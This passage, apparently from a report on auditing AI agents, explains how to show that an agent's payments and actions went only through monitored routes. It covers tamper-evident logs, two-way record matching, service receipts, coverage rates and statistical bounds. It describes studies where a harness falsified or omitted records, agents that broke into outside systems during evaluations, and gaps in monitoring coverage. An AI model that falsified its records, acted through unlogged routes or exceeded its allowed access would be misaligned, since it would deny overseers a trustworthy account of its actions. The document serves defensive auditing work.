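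The objection is right that the firm will never eliminate all assumptions. But an auditor can examine routes, unlike a payment that left no record. Credentials, network rules and account permissions exist whether or not anyone uses them, so an auditor can read, count and test them. Three kinds of evidence help, and they have different weaknesses.

**Construction.** If the bank rejects every instruction that doesn't carry the gateway's credential, the firm doesn't need to find every way out of the agent's environment. The agent might reach the bank through an undiscovered exit, but it couldn't make a payment that way. This is the strongest evidence that the agent has no other route to a payment, because it covers routes nobody has thought of. It depends on the bank's check working and the gateway's credential staying secret.

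**Enumeration.** The bank should be able to list every credential, standing order and person with authority to pay from the account. The auditor should get this list from the bank, since the firm may have forgotten an old key. The list should also include everyone who can *create* a new credential. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could read a file, one has to check whether O'Hara could change the file's permissions. The auditor also needs the credentials' history, because a list printed on 31 March would omit a key that the bank issued on the 9th and cancelled on the 12th.

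**Tests.** A refused request shows that one route was closed at one moment. Tests are the weakest evidence on their own, but they can reveal that a rule in the configuration isn't in force. The test on 2 March provides little assurance about 20 March if someone changed the network rules on the 10th. The firm therefore needs a record of configuration changes and should repeat the tests after each change.

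All this evidence applies to a particular resource and configuration. The invoice firm might show that the gateway was its agent's only way to pay from one account while configuration 14 was in force. That wouldn't cover a second account, or a later configuration with a new tool. It also wouldn't show whether the agent could copy customer files.

The firm must also decide whether people count as routes. Suppose the agent emails a clerk to say that an invoice is due, and the clerk pays it by hand. Nandi and colleagues count any operator who can create a payment attributable to the period as a route the service must mediate. If the firm wants its claim to include payments that staff make at the agent's request, those payments must also go through the gateway.

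The auditor's conclusion depends on the assumption that the bank's credential check works. Khan accepts a similar limit, stating that the deployment's setup, rather than a proof, ensures that every action reaches the gate. An auditor has to stop checking somewhere, and the bank is a reasonable place to stop because it is independent of the agent's team, its credential check protects many other customers, and auditors already rely on the bank for the account balance.

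### Why information is harder to contain

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a harder version of this task, called the confinement problem. The problem is to let a borrowed program use private data while making sure it cannot pass the data on. The invoice agent is in much the same position when it reads suppliers' bank details.

A bank can refuse a payment because the payment happens only if the bank acts, but there is no single place where someone can refuse a disclosure. Anything that the agent can influence and an outsider can observe might carry information. For example, the agent could put information in the reference line of an approved payment, which the supplier reads. Lampson pointed out that a program could even send signals through things nobody designed for communication, such as how heavily it loads a shared computer. A list of credentials would not include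 such channels, and a connection test would not find them.

Some outside connections also have to stay open. The environment that Ciliberto and colleagues describe may keep a link to the company that provides the agent's model, which carries everything the agent sends to the model. Salas argues that sending protected data to a model or a search service needs approval, as a payment does, but doesn't claim a general method for controlling where information goes. An auditor could therefore have good evidence that the agent made no payment outside the gateway, but much weaker evidence that it disclosed no protected data.

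It is often safer to keep confidential data away from the agent altogether. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent has to get a traveller a visa. The Airlock holds the passport, and the agent can ask it to send the passport to the consulate but never receives the contents. The invoice firm could likewise keep suppliers' bank details in the gateway, so that the agent needs only the identifier S-118 to pay that supplier.

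## Why a tamper-proof log can still be incomplete

A firm that cannot close every route to the bank may instead assure its auditor that nobody has altered the log. This is a claim about integrity, which means that entries remain as the harness or gateway wrote them. To judge the March payments, the auditor also needs evidence of completeness, which means that the log has an entry for every payment. A firm can have excellent evidence of integrity without having any evidence of completeness.

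An unaltered log can also contain an entry for something that never happened. Zhao takes the distinction between occurrence (the recorded events took place) and completeness (every event has a record) from the international auditing standard ISA 315.

### What a signature, a hash chain and a checkpoint each prove

All three techniques use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

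To sign an entry, the harness combines the entry's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. The signature doesn't show whether the text is true or how many other entries there were. If someone deletes a signed entry, the signatures on the other entries remain valid.

A hash chain links the entries. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, each link is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), so every link depends on all the entries before it. With shortened, invented values, the invoice agent's log might look like this:

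```
entry 1   INV-2041   S-118   EUR 1840   H(start, entry 1) = a3f0
entry 2   INV-2042   S-207   EUR  610   H(a3f0, entry 2)  = 71c9
entry 3   INV-2044   S-131   EUR 2275   H(71c9, entry 3)  = e25b
```

If someone deletes entry 2, the link stored with entry 3 no longer matches. But the hash function uses no secret, so that person could recalculate the links from there on. Signing each link stops anyone without the key from doing this, but the team that runs the agent may have the key. Someone could also delete entries from the end, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without entry 3.

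A checkpoint is a copy, held by an outside party, of the latest link. If the firm deposits `e25b` with a timestamping service on the evening of 31 March, any later change to those three entries produces a final link that doesn't match the deposited copy. The checkpoint protects only entries made before the deposit, so a firm that deposits one every night could still rewrite a day's entries before that night's deposit.

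| What happened to the log | Signed entries | Signed chain | Signed chain with outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key changed an entry | shows | shows | shows |
| Someone without the key deleted an entry from the middle | no sign | shows | shows |
| Someone cut off the latest entries | no sign | no sign | shows, if the checkpoint came after them |
| Someone with the key rewrote old entries | no sign | no sign | shows, if the checkpoint came after them |
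| Nobody ever wrote the entry | no sign | no sign | no sign |

Such a log is better called "tamper-evident" than "tamper-proof", because these techniques reveal changes but don't prevent them. The draft internet standard on agent authorization requires tamper-evident audit records. When a firm claims that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof", Zhao would have the auditor check the signatures and the chain against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds. The auditor would test completeness separately, against a record the agent doesn't write.

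### Why an unwritten entry leaves the chain intact

The signatures, links and checkpoint are computed only from the entries the harness wrote. If it wrote no entry for the hidden €920 payment, they would be identical whether or not the agent made that payment.

Zhao's Corollary 3 states that no combination of signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the audited party's entries can justify the verdict "supported" if a violating action could always have taken place without changing the independent records. Corollary 1 makes the same assumption. If the party leaves a violation out of its log, the signed entries and the checkpoint are the same as they would be without the violation, and both still verify, so the earlier proof also applies here.

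The checkpoint is the part most likely to mislead, because an independent party holds it. That party, the timestamping service, received only a hash, so it can confirm that the log had reached `e25b` by the evening of 31 March, but not what the agent did that day.

If the gateway is the only route to the bank and another team writes its log, neither the assumption nor the corollary holds. Integrity checks are then well worth having because they protect a record that was complete when the gateway wrote it. Frequent checkpoints also help when the agent's team controls the log. If the team learns in April that a March payment was improper, it can no longer remove the entry without leaving evidence. To omit an entry undetected, the team has to act before the next checkpoint, when it may not yet know which entries will be embarrassing.

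### Twenty-eight false records that verified

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a working harness, the coding agent aider. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's own record, then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28 records. A separate ledger, which the test environment kept outside the harness, revealed all 28 falsehoods.

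The chain's score follows from the design, because each record was false before the harness hashed it. The ledger's perfect score comes from an easy test, in which the researchers already knew what was false and used a single harness. More surprisingly, the same comparison found tool calls missing from records nobody had interfered with. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, another widely used harness, rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this or a similar rejection, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with a GPT-5.5 model.

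Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so the 9% rate is a poor estimate for any other harness. The incomplete SWE-agent records looked orderly from beginning to end.

Careful reading could not replace the ledger. The researchers made one small change to each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Omissions were harder to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones, a difference too small to be useful. It flagged all 14 records with an invented sentence, probably because an added sentence,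 unlike a missing reply, can contradict the text around it.

A firm should not expect its agent software to supply the second record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, and one of those includes a checksum that the software calculates. The researchers used a language model to assess the source code. The result was the same with a model from another vendor, but people did not check this particular finding.

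### Matching two records in both directions

Given two records of the same activity, an auditor can look for each entry of one in the other, and then do the same in reverse. For the invoice agent, the result might be:

```
harness trace           gateway log             finding
g-5512   EUR 1840       g-5512   EUR 1840       match
g-5513   EUR  610       none                    in the trace only
none                    g-5519   EUR  920       in the gateway log only
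```

An auditor can find payments the harness omitted by checking each gateway entry against the trace, and can find trace entries with no matching payment request at the gateway by checking in the other direction. An auditor who checks in only one direction will miss one of the two unmatched lines. Neither line proves misconduct. The €610 request in the trace may have failed before it reached the gateway, and a clerk with the same credentials may have sent the €920 payment in the gateway log. In Zhao's teaching case, the agent's signed log verifies, but the gateway has one more email than the log, and the sender is unknown because the account is shared.

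Dai and colleagues recorded their ledger at two points that every harness in the study had to use. At one they logged the messages between the harness and the model, and at the other they logged the programs started and files changed on the machine. A mechanical check then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions.

An audit is harder than the test with aider, because the auditor has one unfamiliar record and no original to compare it with. In a trial under those conditions, the check found 109 of 115 alterations across five record formats. False alarms depended heavily on the rules for text a harness may legitimately add. The check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the rules the researchers had set beforehand. It flagged only one after they extended the rules, but they had read the records by then, so they fixed the rules in advance for 84 more runs with a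 third vendor's model. In those runs, the check found 64 of 66 alterations, and its search for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Its search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

The study is good evidence that two-way matching works on short coding tasks. It covered 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, and every new record format needed its own rule for splitting records into comparable pieces. A firm whose agents run for days should expect to spend some time on those rules before it can rely on the alarms.

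Each entry should also count as a match only once. If the trace lists two payments of €610 and the gateway has one, a check that asks only whether a €610 payment exists will accept both. The researchers' first version of the check had this weakness, and a one-line fix removed it.

Two records can agree even when both are wrong. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness report a passing test both to the model and in its own record, whatever the real result. The ledger's copy of the messages then contained the same false result. The other half of the ledger recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the false report in all 11 runs where the test had failed. But an exit code is less detailed than the test's output. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so if a harness changed only the wording of that result,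 neither half of the ledger would reveal the change.

Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers compared the ledger's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with the model provider's copies, and they were identical. An auditor could ask for the same comparison if the provider stores the calls.

If both recorders miss an action, the two records still agree. In the 84 runs, the researchers confined each agent to a network whose only exit passed through the ledger's recorder, so whether their ledger was complete depended on closing the other routes. A payment is also neither a program start nor a file change on the invoice firm's machine, so the firm would need the gateway's log or the bank's to match payments.

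### Receipts from the service that acts

A bank is a good source for the second record because it carries out the payment and has no part in running the agent. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent calls should keep such a record. The proposed system, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent sends its request with an authorization token. The token contains an encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
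2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. It encrypts the receipt for the owner and signs it with its own key.
4. The service sends the receipt to a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, verifies the signatures, and decrypts the contents.

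The agent and its operating team never hold the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt. They also cannot delete one from the public log without leaving evidence. However, the receipt contains only a hash of the request. If the harness lost the original request, the owner would learn that the agent had made a payment but not to whom, unless the bank added that information.

A service that receives no call issues no receipt. Figuera acknowledges that an owner with an empty log cannot tell an idle agent from one that acted elsewhere. A service could also collude with the agent's operator to issue false receipts, and Sello cannot detect this collusion from a single receipt.

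Even when every service has issued its receipts, the owner may not get them all. The owner can verify that each returned receipt is in the log, but this doesn't prove that the log returned every receipt matching the search. If the log holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all ten will verify. Figuera suggests three remedies: have the log sign a statement that its answer is exhaustive, download the whole log and search it locally, or have services send each receipt to several independent logs. The first version of Sello does not guarantee a complete set.

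The search also misses any receipts issued under a token the owner doesn't know about. If the agent used a second credential, the receipts for those actions would be filed under a different reference. A bank statement lists every payment from the account, whichever credential was used, so receipts would add little for the invoice firm's payments. They would be more useful for a service that gives its customers no statement, such as document storage.

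Producing a receipt took about half a millisecond of computing time on a laptop with a simulated log, so the computation probably isn't preventing adoption. Services have little reason to issue receipts for someone else's audit, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

### A list fixed before the work starts

A missing record is easier to notice if someone wrote down beforehand how many there should be. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies this to experiments on AI agents, where the person reporting the results might prefer to leave out some runs. Zhu and Chang tested it on 30 simulated sales transactions between a language-model seller and 15 buyer profiles, each under two conditions.

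Before running any of the 30 transactions, the researchers signed a list of them all and obtained an outside timestamp for it. The first transaction's entry ticket came five milliseconds after the timestamp. Each transaction then had to end in a signed receipt, including the six in which the buyer rejected the offer, and a hash chain linked the receipts.

The verifier confirmed that the set of 30 receipts was complete. The researchers then withheld the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, just as the invoice log did without its third entry, but the verifier now reported coverage as inconclusive because the list had 30 transactions and only 29 receipts were present. The claim that the experiment's accounts were complete became inconclusive as well.

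A full set of receipts can still contain too little information to check a claim. In another test, Zhu and Chang kept all 30 receipts but withheld the encrypted details of the buyers and transactions. The coverage check still passed, but the verifier could no longer recalculate figures such as the seller's profit. The invoice firm would have the same problem if it had a record of every payment in March but had lost the suppliers' names.

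The list can help detect a missing item only if that item is on it. Zhu and Chang's method cannot detect a transaction that somebody kept out of the system, so they attach a warning to every passed check that it holds only for transactions that entered. In their test, a single operator also held all the keys, so making the list and running the transactions were separated technically but not organisationally. If the same team writes the list and does the work, it can leave inconvenient items off from the start.

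Lists suit experiments because the researcher decides how many runs there will be. An agent with a shell tool decides its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them in advance. The invoice firm could still commit each morning to a list of the invoices due that day. This would reveal an invoice that the agent skipped or whose record went missing, but not the €920 payment to the unlisted supplier, which was never due. The firm would find that payment by looking for an invoice to match each line of the bank statement.

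### When the comparison comes late

A second record is useful only once somebody reads it, and in 2026 two AI developers discovered months afterwards what their agents had done on other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it found its model's June access to an Australian government portal in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. The article doesn't specify which records revealed the access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company discovered three break-ins, the earliest from April, when it reviewed its own transcripts on 23 and 24 July. SecurityWeek reports that in August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in a batch of transcripts the first review had missed.

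The invoice firm can shorten such a delay by matching the gateway's log against the bank's list of payments every evening. It should also count the log files first, because a batch left out of the comparison produces no mismatches, and the result looks the same as if every record had matched.

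## Measuring coverage and bounding what was not seen

The bank's list of payments also gives the firm a total to compare with the gateway's log. The coverage rate is the share of all relevant actions that the log recorded, with the total taken from a source independent of the log. With this rate, an auditor can calculate how far the clean entries limit the possible number of violations, and how many violations could be among the unrecorded actions.

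### Where the total comes from

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, defines coverage for events that a firm has decided it must record:

C = M / N_expected

N_expected is the number of events the firm's rules required in the period, such as one payment entry for each approved invoice. M is the number of those events with at least one validated entry. An event with three entries counts once, so duplicates cannot raise the rate.

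Suppose the accounts department approved 800 invoices for payment in March, and the gateway's log contains 790 entries for them. Fourteen of these are repeats from retried requests, so the log covers 776 invoices and C is 97%. If the firm had counted the repeats, it would have reported almost 99%.

The 800 comes from the department's list of approved invoices. If the firm took the total from the log, it would get 776 out of 776, or 100%. It would still get 100% if half the entries disappeared, because each lost entry would reduce both numbers by one. Brömme therefore warns against inferring N_expected only from the observed records. The total should come from an independently defined and versioned source, such as a workflow specification. If the source had no version numbers, a firm could drop a requirement in April and report better coverage without recording anything more.

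The coverage rate also depends on the unit counted. Suppose the 24 missing invoices were for €5,000 each and all 800 invoices totaled €1.2 million. The log then covers 97% of the invoices but only 90% of the money.

As Brömme points out, even a rate of 100% would not prove that the log is complete. Nobody expected the €920 payment to the unlisted supplier, so it is counted in neither M nor N_expected. To include unexpected payments, the firm can take its total from the bank statement.

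The effects of shell commands are harder to count, because no such statement exists for them. The firm might use a firewall's count of connections, but that doesn't cover files the agent changed. Brömme's model is conceptual, and later experiments will have to test whether C gives auditors useful signals in practice. A firm that tries it will probably find it harder to list the expected events than to do the division.

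### A perfect score when nothing was expected

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a different measure. In this design, each action carries a certificate, and the software that runs the agent can add receipts at four stages: before the model's input, before a tool call, after it, and before the output. Wang scores the receipts for each action as follows:

| Stages expected | Receipts present | Score |
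|---|---|---|
| One or more | Any number | Expected stages with a receipt, divided by expected stages |
| None | At least one | 1 |
| None | None | 0 |

When the operator has specified which stages to expect, the score works like Brömme's ratio for a single action. Otherwise, a single receipt is enough for a perfect score.

Suppose an agent takes ten actions. For five of them, the operator expects receipts from all four stages and gets two, so each scores 0.5. For the other five, the operator has specified no expected receipts and gets one for each action, so each scores 1. The average is 0.75. If the operator had expected all four stages for every action, the last five would have scored 0.25 each and the average would have been 0.375, so leaving out those expectations doubled the score.

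An action with an unexpected receipt has some evidence behind it, so a score of 0 would also mislead. Reporting no score would be better. Brömme takes this view, writing that coverage cannot be meaningfully computed without a model of what to expect. *When Sensors Fail* (Huang and Chang, 2026) likewise leaves its ratio undefined when there are no readings to score.

Wang reports a receipt completeness of 0.516 on a benchmark of 96 traces, made by replaying 24 test cases on four kinds of agent software. Wang says the value is low because the benchmark deliberately includes software that can only import records after the event. The figure therefore depends on the mix of software in the benchmark and doesn't estimate what a typical firm would record. Wang also withholds the individual test cases, so outsiders cannot check how many traces, if any, scored 1 because nothing was expected.

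### Published figures and what they count

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was outside its monitoring. In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), the report estimated that 99.2% of the traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had been eligible for monitoring in July, as had 75% to 94% of one class of OpenAI's internal API traffic.

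OpenAI's March figure and the API estimate are compatible because they have different denominators. The March figure is a share of traffic from coding agents, while the API estimate is a share of the traffic that agents sent through the Responses API to models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. A company can monitor nearly all of its coding agents and still miss a quarter of what other agents do through another interface.

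The March figure and the Codex estimate are closer in subject but still differ. The 99.2% estimate leaves 0.8% of Codex traffic ineligible, at least eight times the share OpenAI gave in March. Both can be right, because they describe dates about four months apart and may cover different agents or use different units. But neither can be used to confirm the other, and an auditor who received both should ask what changed.

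Eligible traffic can still go unreviewed if its record is lost before it reaches the monitor, so an eligibility rate is at best an upper limit on the share of traffic that is monitored.

Combining such percentages into one rate for the company requires knowing how much traffic each class contains. Suppose a company monitors 99% of its coding-agent requests and 80% of its other requests. If the two classes are equal in size, it monitors 89.5% overall. If coding agents send 90% of the requests, it monitors 97.1%. In that second case, the company could truthfully publish 99%, 97.1% or 80%, depending on which requests it counted.

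A rate based on planted tests has another kind of denominator. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on company computers. It detected all 12 agent episodes in a test set the researchers built themselves. An episode counted as detected if the program caught it in most runs, but it caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five. Counted by run, the rate is therefore at most 56 out of 60, or 93%.

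Planted tests are useful because the tester knows the exact total, but they are limited because the tester also chose what to plant. Even if those 12 episodes had been a random sample of real unapproved agents, a perfect result would have been compatible with the program missing as many as 22% of such agents. They were not a random sample, so the result gives no reliable rate for kinds of agents the researchers didn't think to include.

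### How far clean entries limit the violation rate

Suppose the invoice firm sends the agent's outgoing connections through a proxy that logs each destination. In March, a firewall counted 10,000 connections from the agent's machine but kept only the total. The proxy logged 9,400 of them, all to permitted destinations. The other 600, or 6%, did not pass through the proxy.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often something happens when it has not happened in n trials. If each connection independently has a probability p of breaking the rules, the chance that n connections are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a clean log would be a surprise if p were any larger:

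(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 9,400 clean connections, p is about 0.03%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 connections through the proxy break the rules.

This bound describes how the agent tends to behave on that route. It is useful for predicting similar months, or when the auditor has read only a sample of the entries. A random sample of 300 clean entries, for example, gives a bound of 1%. If the auditor has read every entry, the bound adds nothing to a claim about March alone, because the auditor already knows that none of the 9,400 logged connections broke the rules.

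The 600 connections that bypassed the proxy need separate treatment. The log contains nothing about them, so the evidence allows any number of them to have broken the rules, from none to all 600. The upper limit for all connections is therefore:

0.94 × 0.03% + 6% ≈ 6.03%

Almost all of this limit comes from the unrouted connections, so collecting more clean entries hardly changes it:

| Clean entries in the proxy's log | Connections that bypass the proxy | Upper limit on the overall violation rate |
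|---|---|---|
| 9,400 | 6% | 6.03% |
| 94,000 | 6% | 6.003% |
| 9,400 | 3% | 3.03% |
| 9,400 | 0% | 0.03% |

Collecting ten times as many clean entries lowers the limit by less than 0.03 percentage points, while sending half of the bypassing connections through the proxy lowers it by 3 points.

Huang and Chang derive the same arithmetic for networks of sensors. They study forecasts that predict a range for a later reading, and ask how often the reading falls within it. If the later reading is missing, nobody can score the forecast. Let v be the share of forecasts with a reading and c the success rate among them. The success rate for all forecasts then lies between vc and vc + 1 − v, so the gap between the bounds equals the unscored share. They stress that these bounds are not a confidence interval, which usually narrows as data accumulate. The bounds narrow only if the share of missing readings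 falls.

The range of possible success rates can be very wide in practice. In one set of road-traffic records, 1,618,824 forecasts were issued after long sensor outages, but only 123,099 of them, about 7.6%, could be scored. Of those, 86.4% succeeded. Depending on how the unscored forecasts turned out, the success rate for all the forecasts could be anywhere from about 6.6% to 99%.

The 6.03% limit allows for every bypassing connection to be a violation. Most of them are probably software updates and other routine traffic, so an auditor might find the limit far too pessimistic. The auditor could instead assume, for example, that a bypassing connection is at most ten times as likely to break the rules as a logged one, which lowers the limit to about 0.05%. If the factor is 100, the limit is about 0.22%.

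The result depends mostly on this assumption, which the proxy's log cannot support. Connections may bypass the proxy because an unusual program made them, which is a reason to expect them to differ from the logged ones. An auditor who uses such a factor should state it and explain where it comes from.

It is usually better to examine some of the bypassing connections. Suppose the firm records the destinations of 300 of them, chosen at random, and all are permitted. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of bypassing connections that break the rules, which adds only 0.06 percentage points to the overall limit. That brings the overall limit to about 0.09%, or 0.11% if the auditor wants 95% confidence that both limits hold at once. Those 300 observations lower the overall limit far more than another 84,600 clean entries from the proxy would.

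The rule of three also assumes that the connections are independent, which is often false for an agent. One script may make 100 connections to the same host, so either all 100 break the rules or none does. If the 9,400 connections came from 94 such scripts, the auditor has 94 independent observations instead of 9,400. The limit for the proxy route then rises from 0.03% to about 3%, and the overall limit to about 9%.

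Huang and Chang show how hard it can be to reach a conclusion without assuming independence. Their method allows for any dependence between sensors and between forecasts. Of their 30 main audits, 26 were inconclusive and the other four had nothing to score. An auditor of agents can often do better by counting runs or tasks instead of single operations, provided that separate runs are independent. They would not be independent if a fault in the harness's configuration affected them all.

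### Estimating the total from two lists

The firewall gave the firm a total. Without such a count, the firm may still have two incomplete lists of the same actions, and it can estimate the total from how much they overlap. Biologists developed this method to count wild animals. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. Researchers now use it to estimate how many cases an official register has missed.

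Suppose the invoice firm wants to know how many files its agent changed in March. The harness's trace lists 900 changes. A kernel-level sensor that lost many events under load lists 500, and 450 changes appear on both lists. The trace therefore contains 90% of the changes that the sensor recorded. If the trace also contains 90% of all the other changes, its 900 entries are 90% of the total, which is 1,000. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the overlap:

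N = 900 × 500 / 450 = 1,000

| | On the sensor's list | Not on the sensor's list |
|---|---|---|
| In the trace | 450 | 450 |
| Not in the trace | 50 | 50 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 950 different changes, so the estimate implies that 50 changes are on neither list.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* gives four strong assumptions behind such an estimate. Applied to the firm's lists, they are:

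| Assumption | What it requires of the two lists | Likely effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed population | Both cover the same period | Too high, if one list includes days that the other doesn't |
| Correct matching | The auditor can tell when two entries describe one change | Too high, if the auditor misses matches |
| Independent lists | A change on one list is no more likely to be on the other | Too low, if the same changes tend to be on both |
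| Equal chances | Every change is equally likely to be recorded | Too low, if the same changes are hard for both recorders |

Matching errors can have a large effect on the estimate. If the auditor failed to match 45 of the 450 shared changes, the overlap would fall to 405 and the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,111.

Dependence between the lists is a greater danger, because it makes the records look more complete than they are. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes an example from medicine. The hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting the case elsewhere, so a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. Similarly, if an agent's harness reports an action to both logs, a fault in the harness can remove it from both. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes checking its program with a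 separate script that shared none of the program's code, but notes that the script read the same kinds of sources and so was not an independent record of the truth.

The possible error is easy to calculate. For two lists, the number of changes on neither list is:

f × (only in the trace × only on the sensor's list) / on both = f × (450 × 50) / 450 = 50f

The factor f measures the dependence between the lists. It equals 1 if they are independent and is greater than 1 if a change on one list is more likely to be on the other.

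| Dependence factor f | Changes on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 975 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 150 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,450 |

Every row fits the lists perfectly because all the rows share the three known counts of 450, 450 and 50. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) makes the general point that any estimate of this kind requires an untestable assumption about how the recorded cases relate to the unrecorded ones. Models with different assumptions can fit the data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals.

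A third list helps only partly. The French review strongly recommends at least three sources, because checking the dependence between two lists requires another one. With three lists, an auditor can see whether two overlap unusually often among the changes the third recorded. But the auditor must still assume something about the changes that none of the three recorded, so Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues are right that more lists don't remove the problem. They advise against making any estimate when nobody can justify that assumption for the data.

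The method fails completely for actions that neither list could have recorded. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) states the relevant condition, which is that the chance of appearing on each list must be "bounded away from zero". Suppose the agent also changed files on a remote server, where neither the trace nor the sensor has a recording point:

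| Changes on the remote server | True total | Trace | Sensor | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 900 | 500 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 6,000 | 900 | 500 | 450 | 1,000 |

The formula uses only the two lengths and the overlap, which the remote changes don't affect. This is a numerical example of Zhao's Lemma 1, since the same records must produce the same answer.

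The lists put an upper limit on the trace's coverage without any assumption about independence. If the matching is correct, the agent made at least 950 changes, because that many appear on at least one list. The trace has 900 of them, so its coverage is at most 94.7%. An auditor can rely on this limit even when the estimate of 1,000 changes is too uncertain to report.

### Kinds of action that have not appeared yet

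An auditor may also want to know whether the agent takes kinds of action that have never appeared in the log. The Good–Turing estimate addresses this question by counting kinds of action as an ecologist would count species.

Auditors can estimate the chance that an agent's next action will be of a new kind from the rarest kinds in the record. If many kinds have appeared only once, others of similar rarity have probably not appeared yet. For a record of n actions in which f₁ kinds appeared exactly once, the estimated chance is f₁/n. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models, using the items that a model produced only once or twice to estimate how much of its knowledge has not appeared in its output.

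Suppose the sensor recorded 20,000 operations by the invoice agent in March. The auditor defines a kind as a program paired with a type of operation, such as "Python opens a file". The record contains 180 kinds, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The chance that the next recorded operation will be of a new kind is about 12/20,000, or 0.06%.

A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, estimates the number of kinds still to appear as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds that appeared twice. Here that is 144/12, or 12, so the auditor would expect about 192 kinds in all. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) uses this estimator to judge whether an event log is long enough to represent the process behind it. A firm could use it the same way to decide whether another month of recording is likely to reveal many new kinds.

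Both results apply only to kinds of operation that the sensor can record. Suppose the agent also performed 40 kinds of operation inside remote services, where the sensor has no hooks. The record would still have 20,000 operations of 180 kinds, with 12 kinds appearing once and 6 appearing twice, so the auditor would still calculate a 0.06% chance of a new kind and about 12 unseen kinds. That estimate covers rare kinds that the sensor would record if they occurred, but not the 40 remote kinds, which might occur every day without appearing in the record.

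A small record can also make the result look too good. If the sensor had recorded 15 operations of three kinds, five of each, no kind would have appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero. *Determining Window Sizes* warns of this effect and recommends a larger sample. Errors can raise the estimate, because a garbled entry may look like a rare kind that appeared once.

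The estimate also depends on how the auditor defines a kind. If the definition included the name of each file, nearly every invoice would create a new kind, and the estimated chance of another would be high. If it included only the type of operation, the auditor might find only a dozen kinds, all common. The auditor should choose the definition before looking at the counts, and it should separate actions that the policy treats differently. If the definition were based on tools alone, a payment to an unlisted supplier would be the same kind as a payment to S-118, so it would never count as new.

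The calculation also assumes that each kind has a fixed chance of occurring. An agent's behavior can change suddenly if the firm installs a new model or adds a tool. If that happened on 20 March, the auditor should make a separate estimate for the days after the change, because the rare kinds from the first 19 days may be of little use in predicting what the new version will do.

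## How an auditor should state what remains uncertain

A coverage rate or an upper limit is of little use unless the reader knows which actions it describes. "The agent followed policy in March" could refer to one bank account or to everything the agent did, and could be based on the bank's records or the agent's own. To prevent misreadings, an auditor can define the exact claim before opening the records and report the gaps beside the conclusion.

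### A claim that records can settle

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each
4. the decision rule, which fixes in advance which findings lead to which verdict

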